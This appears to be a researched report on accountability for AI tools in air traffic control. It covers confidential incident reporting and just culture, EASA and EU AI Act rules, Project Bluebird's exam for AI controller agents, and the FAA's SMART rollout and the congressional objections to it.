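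The law almost certainly increased reporting, but nobody can say which part of it did so, because Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment on the same day, and publicised the change. The fall in 1998 suggests that confidentiality mattered a good deal. In the United States, controllers' reports to NASA's confidential system never exceeded 1,689 a year between 2001 and 2008. In 2010 a newer programme, which the FAA ran with the controllers' union, received 8,474, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Dekker and Laursen conclude that reports rise sharply under confidentiality and can stop completely when courts threaten to expose the people who made them. Their conclusion is based partly on the Danish experience, so it isn't fully independent support.

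A rise in incident reports doesn't show whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. EUROCONTROL's Paul Wilson told FlightGlobal that controllers probably left more than ten incidents unreported for every one they reported. At that ratio, reports could rise elevenfold without any change in the number of incidents.

### Just culture

The Danish law is an early example of just culture, a policy under which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, while the organisation still acts against gross negligence and wilful violations. A no-blame policy would excuse those too.

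EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes just culture a legal requirement across European aviation. Staff must report specified occurrences within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise them for what they report, and must adopt internal rules explaining how they will apply just culture. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. States also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they know about only from a report.

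That last promise is limited, because the regulation makes it subject to national criminal law. A prosecutor who learns of a near miss from a passenger or a newspaper can still open a case. The regulation therefore protects controllers better against their employers than against the courts, even though a court case is what reduced reporting in the Netherlands.

The boundary of gross negligence is also hard to draw. A controller who accepts the conflict tool's advice without checking it has broken the procedure. If colleagues routinely do the same, calling one of them grossly negligent would punish an individual for a bad design. But if one controller does it after repeated warnings while the others check, the provider has a reasonable case for calling it gross negligence.

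### What victims and courts can still claim

Families often want a court to state publicly who was at fault, which a confidential file cannot do. In the AF447 case, family groups said a conviction would formally recognise what they had been through, according to The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* (2026). Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and heads a Brazilian victims' association, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Newsday (2026) that he was still unsatisfied.

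Critics also ask why aviation staff deserve legal protection that other professions lack. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol wants to spread an open incident reporting system across Europe* gives the usual reply, that the protection should apply only where safety management is paramount. This hardly answers the critics, since hospitals could make the same argument. The article also gives a better reply, that other industries might benefit too.

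The conflict with victims is smaller than it first appears, at least in Denmark, because the immunity doesn't cover accidents and the bereaved can still go to court. The public loses access to reports of near-accidents and gets an anonymous annual summary instead. That is a fair exchange if the regulator uses the reports, because people wouldn't file many of them without the promise of confidentiality.

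The Air France conviction suggests how to preserve both interests. The court blamed the airline for failing to act on reports its crews had filed. Holding an organisation to account for ignoring reports gives individuals no reason to stop making them. It might tempt a company to collect fewer reports, but a mandatory system that also sends them to the regulator makes this difficult. The pilots' union SNPL (2026) unsurprisingly welcomed the judgement, because it moved blame from dead pilots to companies. Protecting people who file reports is much easier to defend when someone else is accountable for how those reports are handled.

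### From reports to hazards

Danish reports of runway incursions, in which aircraft or vehicles enter a runway by mistake, show what this can achieve. The regulator began a campaign on incursions in autumn 2002. Its analysts found that most involved private flying, and that the cases were concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006, according to Christensen. The rise may reflect better reporting after the campaign, and the later fall may partly reflect waning interest. Still, disciplining 52 pilots individually would probably not have revealed that so many had got lost at the same airport.

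Naviair also found that many dangerous situations came from misunderstandings between pilots and controllers, which it couldn't correct alone. It set up a forum with the safety officers of the main Danish airlines, who meet twice a year to share what they have learned.

Analysts can use AI to look for combinations of causes that have not yet led to an accident. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool that drafts hazard scenarios in the style of NASA's confidential reports. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a diversion. A language model then proposes contributing factors, such as icing at night and a breakdown in communication, and writes a short account of how they could combine.

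Each scenario comes with links to the most similar real reports and a plausibility score. The score depends on how many of the proposed combinations of causes have occurred before with the same outcome. For example, two causes that had each preceded a diversion, but never together, would score 1 out of 2. One precedent counts as much as a thousand, so the score doesn't measure probability.

The team sampled 9,964 reports and kept a fifth for testing. In their preferred configuration, 13 per cent of the scenarios were invalid, for instance because they had the wrong outcome. A second version, in which a separate algorithm chooses the factors and the language model only writes the account, produced no invalid scenarios. A scenario counted as valid if its fields contained permitted values, even if the story made no sense. The models were small, and newer models would probably write better accounts.

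The links offer limited traceability because they lead to test reports that resemble the scenario, but the model didn't use those reports to write it. An analyst can see that something similar has happened, but not what the model based the scenario on. The tool also has the same gaps as the reports, since people report the hazards they noticed and survived.

Mascia and colleagues insist that analysts, not the tool, classify each scenario and decide whether it enters the hazard log, which keeps an identifiable person accountable for the decision. But the scenarios are fluent and plausible, and accepting them could become as routine as accepting a conflict tool's advice. A provider should ask analysts to record why they accepted or rejected each one. Analysts also need to know which scenarios the tool can't generate. Its designers left out the fields describing a second aircraft to keep the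 prompts short, so an air traffic control analyst would still have to look elsewhere for collision scenarios.

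## What do regulators ask of AI-based systems in aviation?

European regulators want anyone proposing an AI-based system for aviation to state its limits before people rely on it. An analyst who drafts hazard scenarios with HaGen, for example, needs to know which hazards the tool leaves out. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA suggests questions for applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?" Little of what EASA asks about AI is legally binding yet, so providers and manufacturers have to distinguish the rules they must obey from drafts that may change.

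### How the AI Act reaches a control room

The EU's AI Act affects air traffic control mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation regulation. The amendment requires the European Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are "safety components". These requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

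A duty to take a requirement into account is weaker than a duty to apply it. The Commission can adapt the requirements to aviation, but under an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it should do so without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures.

Under the same law, Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. This created no new duty for providers or manufacturers, because the article binds the Commission, and only when it next writes aviation rules. The deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 apply to the Act's own high-risk rules and don't postpone Article 108.

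The July law also extended Article 108 to the Commission's powers over air traffic controllers and their training, which are in Articles 50 and 53 of the aviation regulation. The article already covered the powers over air navigation service providers and the makers of their equipment, in Articles 43 and 47, as the headings reprinted by Gibraltar Laws (2018) show. Although the addition was labelled a technical correction in the law, it matters for accountability because the Commission would otherwise have had to consider human oversight when regulating a tool, but not when regulating the training of the people who oversee it.

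The law now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only efficiency or convenience don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The conflict tool clearly counts. A tool that proposes shorter routes to save fuel is harder to classify. Its maker could call it an efficiency aid, but a bad shortcut could send one aircraft into the path of another. Whether that danger is real depends on how reliably controllers catch bad shortcuts, so the provider would need evidence about its controllers as well as the software.

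### Rules, guidance and drafts

Air navigation service providers in the EU must already follow Regulation 2017/373, which covers safety management and changes to their systems. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), from a European research project, concludes that under this regulation the provider should validate and approve an AI assistant through its own safety management system.

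EASA published its first concept paper on machine learning in December 2021 and Issue 2 in March 2024. It describes Issue 2 as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but may refer to it when setting the terms for a particular project's approval. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements for a product with features that existing standards don't cover. A manufacturer may therefore have to meet part of the guidance years before a general rule exists.

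In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says the proposal introduces general requirements instead of adapting existing regulations. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

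EASA had not yet issued the second proposal as of 10 September 2026, according to Ryan's AVweb article *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). It had also not published its responses to comments on the first. Much work remains, since EASA's plan for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including the rules on air traffic control providers, their ground equipment and controllers' licences.

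| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 108 of the AI Act | Applies from 27 July 2026 | Binds the Commission when it writes aviation rules |
| Regulation 2017/373 | Already in force | Binds providers, but isn't specific to AI |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, unless EASA makes it a condition of a project |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
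| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come on 10 September 2026 |

### From assistance to advanced automation

EASA classifies AI by the relationship between the system and the person using it. The table applies its four levels to air traffic control.

| Level | What the system does | Example | The person's role |
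|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software sorts a year of radar recordings by type of traffic | None during the task |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The conflict tool proposes a descent, and the controller gives the instruction by radio | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A computer directs the basic flights in a shared sector, and the controller can take them back | Oversees and intervenes |
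| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Software runs a quiet sector at night | Remote or absent |

EASA's early work divided Level 3 into "more autonomous" and "fully autonomous" AI, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. EASA now calls the level "advanced automation", which is a better name because "autonomous" can suggest that the software is accountable for its own actions.

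A provider can't tell from EASA's Level 2 alone what evidence it will have after an incident, because the level seems to include both tools that wait for the controller's approval and tools that act unless the controller objects. The two kinds leave very different records. EASA's distinction between cooperation and collaboration doesn't separate them, but Sheridan's ten-level scale does, so a provider would do well to use both classifications.

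The classification also gives manufacturers a reason to describe their products modestly. Ryan reports that one finalist in an EASA competition, FOR-DEC AI, helps airline crews organise information and compare options. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," says its maker, Kairós. If that is right, the system belongs at Level 1 and the pilot stays accountable for the choice. But the statement doesn't show that pilots can perform this role. EASA asks whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and a manufacturer could answer by testing whether crews notice when the software leaves out the best option.

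### Purpose and limits

EASA asks applicants to define the task a system supports, the decisions it may influence and its operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The conflict tool's domain might be airliners in normal flight above 24,500 feet, so an airliner would leave the domain as soon as it began an emergency descent.

A person or the software then has to notice that the limit no longer holds. The controller is a poor choice for this during an emergency, so the software should detect what it can measure, such as an unusually fast descent, and withdraw its advice. Supervisors could handle slower changes, such as a temporary airspace closure, and add them to the checklist for the position relief briefing.

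In SafeTeam's report, the British regulator, the CAA, assesses a digital assistant for en-route controllers. The assistant didn't account for differences in procedure between London's airspace and Scotland's, or for how experienced a controller was. A provider that tested it in one region would therefore need new evidence before using it in the other.

Asking what a tool is for can also reveal that it isn't needed. Another SafeTeam prototype warned pilots that their landing approach was likely to become unstable, meaning outside the limits for a safe landing, but didn't suggest what to do. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognised unstable approaches and knew how to respond. The tool might still help a tired crew, but it would give every crew another message to read shortly before landing, so its developers should have to show that the benefit justifies the distraction.

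### Explanations for the moment of use

EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Issue 2 separates explanations used during operations from those meant for developers and later analysis. For example, a controller with seven minutes before a conflict might have time to ask why the conflict tool recommends a descent rather than a turn. With three minutes left, the altitude the advice is based on would be more useful than the reasoning. An engineer investigating the next day would want both, along with the data and the model version.

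The CAA criticised the en-route assistant for showing no confidence intervals or other measure of uncertainty, which could limit controllers' trust. Adding a number wouldn't necessarily help, because a controller could easily mistake the 94 per cent in the conflict tool's sample log for confidence in the advice itself. So the display should state what the estimate depends on, for example "if climbing to 350".

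### Alerting, override and recovery

According to EASA's paper, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and a workable human role includes responsibility, training, alerting, override and recovery. An alert signals that the system needs the controller's attention. An override lets the controller stop the system or replace its decision. Recovery means returning traffic to a safe and manageable state, which can take much longer.

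A provider could do well on the first two and badly on the third. NATS noticed at once when its flight-planning software stopped in August 2023, but entering plans by hand couldn't handle normal traffic. A test of an override should therefore begin with an unexpected handover and continue until the controller has every aircraft safely separated, because pressing the button is only a small part of the work.

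Issue 2 also treats error management and failure management separately. An error here is a person's mistake in working with the system, while a failure is a fault in the system itself. The eastbound airliner's outdated clearance came from an error, so a display that showed only failures would not have revealed it.

### Training the people who oversee it

The amended AI Act's general rule on AI literacy requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but doesn't require them to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Air traffic control needs a stricter approach, because a provider puts a particular controller in charge of a sector and has to know whether that person can do the job.

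EASA could set such a standard when it amends the controller licensing rules, as it plans to do. A course on how machine learning works would be relatively easy to add. But Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still made mistakes when it was, so an examiner should also test what controllers do when a tool fails or gives bad advice. Controllers would need to retake the test after a major software update, since the new version might fail in ways they hadn't practised for.

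### Monitoring after approval

An AI-based system can get worse without anyone changing it. EASA asks how organisations will detect declining performance, cyber threats, misuse and data drift. Data drift occurs when the data a system receives gradually becomes different from the data it learned from. For example, a model that predicts climbs may become less accurate as airlines buy new types of aircraft. The CAA found that the en-route assistant had no way of detecting such a decline.

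Monitoring a conflict tool is particularly difficult because controllers act on its predictions. If the tool predicts a conflict and the controller turns one of the aircraft, nobody can observe whether the conflict would have happened. The provider can compare predictions with the paths of aircraft that controllers left alone, but this sample will contain fewer of the difficult cases. The provider could also replay recorded traffic and test the climb predictions separately, up to the moment a controller intervened.

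The CAA encourages continuous monitoring of safety indicators, such as the number of controller interventions and the time taken to resolve conflicts. Fewer interventions or faster resolution could mean either that the tool has improved or that controllers have stopped checking it. A provider would need to examine some individual decisions to find out which.

### How much evidence is enough?

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It suggests that an AI-based tool that an approved organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output for safety without such a check, the organisation should have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

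Accepting human checking as a substitute for qualification is a sensible way to avoid months of testing for a tool whose mistakes somebody will certainly catch. But it also rewards an organisation for overstating how much its staff check. Before an authority accepts the substitute, it should ask how staff check the output, what independent evidence they use, and how many planted errors they find.

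### When nobody is at the desk

Proposed Issue 3 extends EASA's guidance to Level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. When EASA (2026) announced the draft, it said the human end user might be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

EASA's September paper, published three months later, says authorities should ask applicants who "remains responsible for the decision or action" when automation is advanced. Asking early is useful because the answer affects the design. But applicants have an interest in naming somebody else, so authorities will eventually need a common rule for judging the answers.

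The answer differs between the two kinds of Level 3 operation. Suppose one supervisor watches five night sectors from another building and receives an alert two minutes before two aircraft lose separation. As in the shared sector at Maastricht, it would be fair to hold the supervisor accountable for the outcome only if trials had shown that supervisors could usually respond in time.

When no human is present, nobody can be accountable for failing to intervene. By Lacher and colleagues' reasoning, accountability would belong to the people who could have affected the outcome earlier. The manufacturer would be accountable for the system's stated limits, and the provider for approving the system and deciding to use it that night. The provider would also need a named person to decide whether to use it that night, since conditions might be outside the limits even if the original approval was sound.

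An unattended system is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The words "take into account" in Article 108 may allow the Commission to accept other safeguards in aviation. If it does, it should explain what replaces the person, because merely redefining oversight to include checks made beforehand would hide the fact that no one oversees the system during use.

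### Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act does not bind Britain. In SafeTeam's report, the UK's CAA says aviation authorities have no dedicated certification route for tools that only forecast traffic complexity. In its view, a line of accountability already exists because operations manuals name the people who make decisions. Certification becomes a higher priority when a tool goes beyond advice and plays a primary role in safety-critical work.

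That boundary is reasonable if regulators apply it to how people use a tool, not just to its description. A forecast labelled advisory may still determine decisions if nobody questions it.

The CAA also says that liability currently falls on the controller who decides how to resolve a conflict. It identifies a "liability gap" because developers, providers and controllers have no formal understanding of how they share accountability. The main problem is that the controller may be liable for something others controlled, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. This isn't strictly a gap, because the controller is liable. An employer would often pay the compensation, but that wouldn't protect the controller's licence or reputation. The CAA's comments are about a research prototype and are not settled British policy, and they leave providers and developers to work out how to divide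 accountability.

The United States relies more on its existing aviation rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It warns against treating AI as if it were a person, and it distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. This distinction bears directly on Matthias's responsibility gap.

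Smith, Roth, Sarter and colleagues produced human-factors guidance for the FAA's own systems in 2025. Its role differs from that of EASA's guidance because the FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating it, and so can write good human-factors practice into its contracts without waiting for a new regulation. EASA doesn't run control centres, so it has to persuade or require other organisations to follow its advice. The American arrangement is quicker, but the same agency buys the system, operates it and judges whether it is safe.

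Europe's approach gives manufacturers more detail about the evidence they will need, but almost five years after EASA's first guidance, the agency's rules for individual parts of aviation were still unfinished. Issue 2 of the guidance covered only machine learning and left large language models for later. Providers can't wait for a rule on every technique, so they will have to justify many early uses under general safety law.

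### What aviation professionals accept

Before proposing its rules, EASA asked European aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses (EASA, 2025). The agency describes the result as cautious optimism.

The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because each person had eight scenarios to accept or reject. If people rejected each scenario independently and at the same rate, a rate of about 13 per cent would be enough for two-thirds to reject at least one. Someone who dislikes one use will probably dislike others, so the true average rejection rate could be higher. The survey still doesn't show that two-thirds of professionals oppose AI in general. For a provider, whether professionals accept a particular tool matters more than either figure.

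Respondents' main concerns included privacy, accountability, safety and the limits of AI's performance. They also feared that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks, and a large majority wanted strong regulation and supervision. The fear of losing skills has some experimental support, so regulators should measure that risk and not treat the fear only as resistance to change.

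According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), EASA was also preparing a survey in 2026 to ask the general public whether they accept AI that makes recommendations or even decisions, and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. Many passengers will probably say that operators must, although passengers already rely on engine controls that no pilot can override.

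## How are AI tools for air traffic control tested and brought into service?

Researchers in Britain tested experimental AI software that would do a controller's job with an exam for trainee controllers, and it failed. In the United States, the FAA introduced an AI tool that plans traffic before controllers handle it, starting around Washington in September 2026 and extending it nationwide seven weeks later. For both kinds of tool, the person accountable for the tool's advice needs enough time to check it, the freedom to refuse it without penalty, and a record of what the advice was based on.

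### A trainee's exam for software

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe Machine Basic Training, the British exam from Project Bluebird, a research partnership that includes NATS. They argue that academic researchers simplify air traffic control to suit their algorithms, so their software learns a different job from the real one. The Bluebird team therefore adapted an existing standard, the five-month Basic course that NATS gives new trainees.

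Trainees on this course work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, using radar and paper flight strips, while somebody plays the pilots over the radio. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, which include how they respond to their own mistakes.

The course is based on UK Regulation 2015/340, which sets the training requirements, and CAP 794, a CAA document that adds detail for each branch of air traffic control. An internal NATS index matches each requirement to a way of teaching and assessing it. The Bluebird team kept the 39 objectives that NATS assesses through practical work and dropped those it tests in written or oral exams, such as aviation law. An assessor who criticises an agent's decision can therefore trace the criticism back to a legal requirement, much as an engineer can trace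 a failed software test to the requirement it checks.

In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped the team describe the required behaviour in more detail. The resulting list has 64 entries, of which 39 are fully in scope, three partly and 22 not at all. Most of the exclusions concern talking and keeping records. Agents don't have to check readbacks, keep the strips up to date or negotiate with neighbouring sectors. They send commands as text in a fixed format, and the simulator updates the strips.

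The team left out tasks that would complicate the software and weren't central to keeping aircraft apart. That is reasonable for a first test, but controllers use several of those tasks to catch misunderstandings and leave evidence. The simulator also allows several transmissions at once, so an agent would never encounter a blocked message like the one that hid the words "pass behind" at Washington.

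### Three half-hour tests

Developers can run the training exercises as often as they like, but the team keeps three 30-minute final exercises hidden from them. For each one, an instructor watches the agent, writes a report and grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads all three reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The assessor has no fixed pass mark and may overlook a small, isolated error but not a pattern of errors. The agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

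The team tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon plans each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, then repeatedly adjusts the plans in search of a safe and efficient combination.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
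| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors wrote that no aircraft lost separation under either one. Trainees have to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that stay safe even if the pilot never receives another instruction. For example, a controller can stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below one that is crossing its path, and clear it higher once the two have passed. Clearing it straight to the higher level might also work, but only if it climbs as fast as expected. In their comments on Hawk, the assessors listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. The instructors' assessment was important because a computer that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks.

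Their reports also helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level, and one failure affected two other sectors. The developers changed its rules, and in August every aircraft reached its level. However, the retest seems to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had already read the reports on them. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises. Testing Hawk on new ones would show whether it is.

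Falcon's solutions looked less like the techniques that instructors teach, so a supervisor might not be able to tell whether an unusual turn was clever or mistaken. The supervisor could follow Hawk's actions much as they follow a colleague's.

### Do the examiners agree?

To test whether grades depended on which instructor gave them, the team replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and others by agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each one. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59. Both figures were clearly higher than when the team shuffled the scores at random. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

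Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but "moderate" would be more accurate. The instructors' grades clearly reflected real differences in the performances, but one instructor's grade shouldn't settle a close case. The assessor reviews three reports, which reduces the risk of that happening. The assessor's final verdict decides whether an agent passes, but the team didn't test whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

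The team also checked its simulator against the one at NATS's training college by replaying instructions that trainees had given. On average, aircraft ended up within about a quarter of a nautical mile horizontally and 40 feet vertically of their original paths, which is close enough to preserve the conflicts in the exercises. But the check compares two simulators, so it can't show how well either represents real aircraft.

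### What a pass would mean

If Hawk also satisfied the assessor on safety, it would have shown a beginner's competence over 90 minutes of simplified traffic. A person who passes the Basic course still needs further training and must qualify on a particular sector before controlling it alone. Instructors know from experience how people who pass tend to develop, but they have no such experience with software, which might handle three exercises well and fail a fourth that any trainee would find easy. A provider would therefore also need to run thousands of automated tests.

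A pass would apply to only one version of the agent, so the provider would have to repeat the exam after every significant change. Hawk's grades changed a great deal in seven months, and a later revision could make them worse again.

The exam can't determine who is accountable for an agent. The behaviours in scope include taking responsibility for one's own performance, but this means detecting and resolving one's own errors. A provider that used Hawk would have to name people accountable for it, including the executive who approved it and an engineer who understood its limits. The grades would then be evidence about their decisions. For example, an executive would find it hard to justify using an agent that had just failed on safety.

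The exam also tests only the agent, not whether a controller can notice its mistakes and take over. Evidence on human monitoring suggests that the controller's role would need a separate, demanding test.

### Agents that look further ahead

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Bluebird agent called Mallard. It is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS routes, each with parallel lanes 3.5 nautical miles to either side. Because the lanes are fixed, Mallard chooses only from a limited set of lanes, levels and speeds, whereas controllers today might turn an aircraft onto any of 72 headings, in steps of 5 degrees.

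Every few seconds, Mallard plans an efficient path for each flight and simulates up to an hour of traffic. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilot responses, and a 15-minute loss of communication. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a standard remedy, such as moving both into their left-hand lanes, then simulates the whole sector again in case the remedy has created another conflict. It is designed to issue clearances only from a plan that passes all these tests. Simulating a loss of communication addresses the weakness for which Hawk and Falcon failed.

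Mallard also links each instruction to the manoeuvre it belongs to and the condition that triggered it. Investigators could use these links to learn why an aircraft turned. The links are better evidence than an explanation generated afterwards because they are part of the process that produced the decision. But investigators couldn't use them to determine whether the simulation was realistic.

So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and British controllers have discussed its approach with the researchers. Kent and colleagues say its full evaluation is ongoing.

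According to Carvell and colleagues, EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype had come closer than any other system to automating controllers' decisions, though it wasn't in operation when they wrote. ARGOS finds solutions using heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of the latest AI methods. This may help with certification, because explicit rules are easier to trace to requirements.

### Supervising or recommending

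A provider with a capable agent could have it recommend each clearance for the controller to accept or reject, or have it run the sector while the controller supervises. The table shows who would answer for what if people were accountable only for results they could have changed.

| | Agent recommends | Agent runs the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues clearances | Controller | Agent |
| Controller answers for | Accepting or rejecting advice they had time to check | Responding to problems they could have noticed and solved in time |
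| Provider answers for | Procedures, training and workload | The same, plus the decision to let the agent issue clearances unchecked |
| Manufacturer answers for | Quality of the advice and the information displayed with it | Performance within stated limits, and warning the controller when the agent reaches them |
| What happens if the controller falls behind | Advice waits | Clearances go out unchecked |

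Suppose a busy sector needs 90 clearances an hour and a controller takes 40 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take the whole hour. If an AI agent only recommends clearances, an overloaded controller leaves its advice waiting on the screen. That delay could be dangerous if two aircraft are converging, but colleagues can see it and the supervisor can restrict traffic. If the agent runs the sector, traffic keeps moving and nothing shows that the controller has stopped checking.

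Under the Maastricht plan for shared sectors, the controller would remain ultimately responsible even for clearances they had no time to check. A provider that wants an agent to run a sector should instead accept accountability for the agent's routine clearances, and limit the controller's duty to interventions that trials have shown are feasible.

Refusing is also harder when the agent runs the sector. A controller who rejects a recommendation has to think of another solution, but one who takes back a flight has to learn what the agent was doing with it and then keep it clear of the flights the agent still controls. Controllers could also be penalized for either kind of refusal if managers judged them by how much traffic they moved.

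Recommending is therefore the better arrangement for now, though controllers can slip into accepting recommendations out of habit. Since 2024, Maastricht has used a tool that reduces this risk by not recommending anything, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the approach behind it. Such displays mark which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict, and controllers choose from the rest, so there is no single answer to accept. Investigators would learn more from that choice than from a click accepting a recommendation, provided the centre also recorded what the display was showing.

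Zou and colleagues say that such displays have helped controllers in experiments but often don't lead them to the most efficient solution. Their own algorithm finds a complete conflict-free path in about three thousandths of a second on average, fast enough for controllers to try out alternatives. They haven't yet tested whether controllers understand its paths. A controller takes thousands of times longer to check a path than the algorithm takes to find it, so computing speed is no longer the obstacle.

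### SMART arrives in Washington

The FAA's SMART tool works mainly before aircraft depart. According to the agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints. It predicts where traffic will build up and helps the FAA and airlines agree on routes and departure times. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

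Officials have given different accounts of how far ahead the new software will predict problems. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release announcing the contract, says the software will address delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had spoken of acting up to two hours before a conflict, according to Travel Tomorrow. A prediction two hours ahead can use the latest weather and the aircraft already flying, while one made months ahead depends mostly on schedules, so good results at one range wouldn't justify relying on the tool at the other.

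The FAA introduced its SMART software quickly. On 16 June 2026, FAA adviser Steve Fulton promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, and said that important functions still needed defining, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Six days later, the agency announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence. It began using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September and extended it to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November.

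Airline dispatchers already used the company's software. Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines says in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that the airline's dispatchers were sceptical at first and had to be convinced that the software was only a decision-making aid. That experience is useful, but a dispatcher plans one airline's flights, while the FAA has to divide limited airspace among competing airlines.

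### Who accepts the advice?

According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send SMART recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

*FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the FAA also says controllers have the final say. That is true of clearances, but a controller doesn't decide whether the facility adopts a traffic plan. If a recommendation sends too many flights through one sector, the local manager should answer for accepting it, the specialists for their analysis, and the controller only for handling the traffic that arrives. Because three groups review each recommendation, each may also rely on the others to have checked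 it properly.

The FAA reported in November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is between three and four reroutes a day. These figures measure efficiency, not safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had caused a problem, the true rate of problems could still be between 1 and 2 per cent.

A suitable safety test would compare SMART's predictions with the traffic that arrived and count how often a reroute overloaded another sector. It would also show how facilities coped when the tool stopped working. SMART doesn't need to pass an exam like Hawk's because it doesn't separate aircraft, but the public should be able to see which tests it had to pass.

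### What Congress and controllers say

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. One critic, Representative Don Beyer, said a conversation with the FAA's head had eased some of his concerns, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

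The lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If it started at launch, the FAA expanded the tool nationwide 40 days before the evaluation was due to end on 20 December. Ryan reports that the FAA's announcement of the expansion didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

House Democrats requested an audit in October. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that validation had been done properly. They asked for an answer by 30 November on what data the FAA had used and how air traffic control would continue during an outage. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

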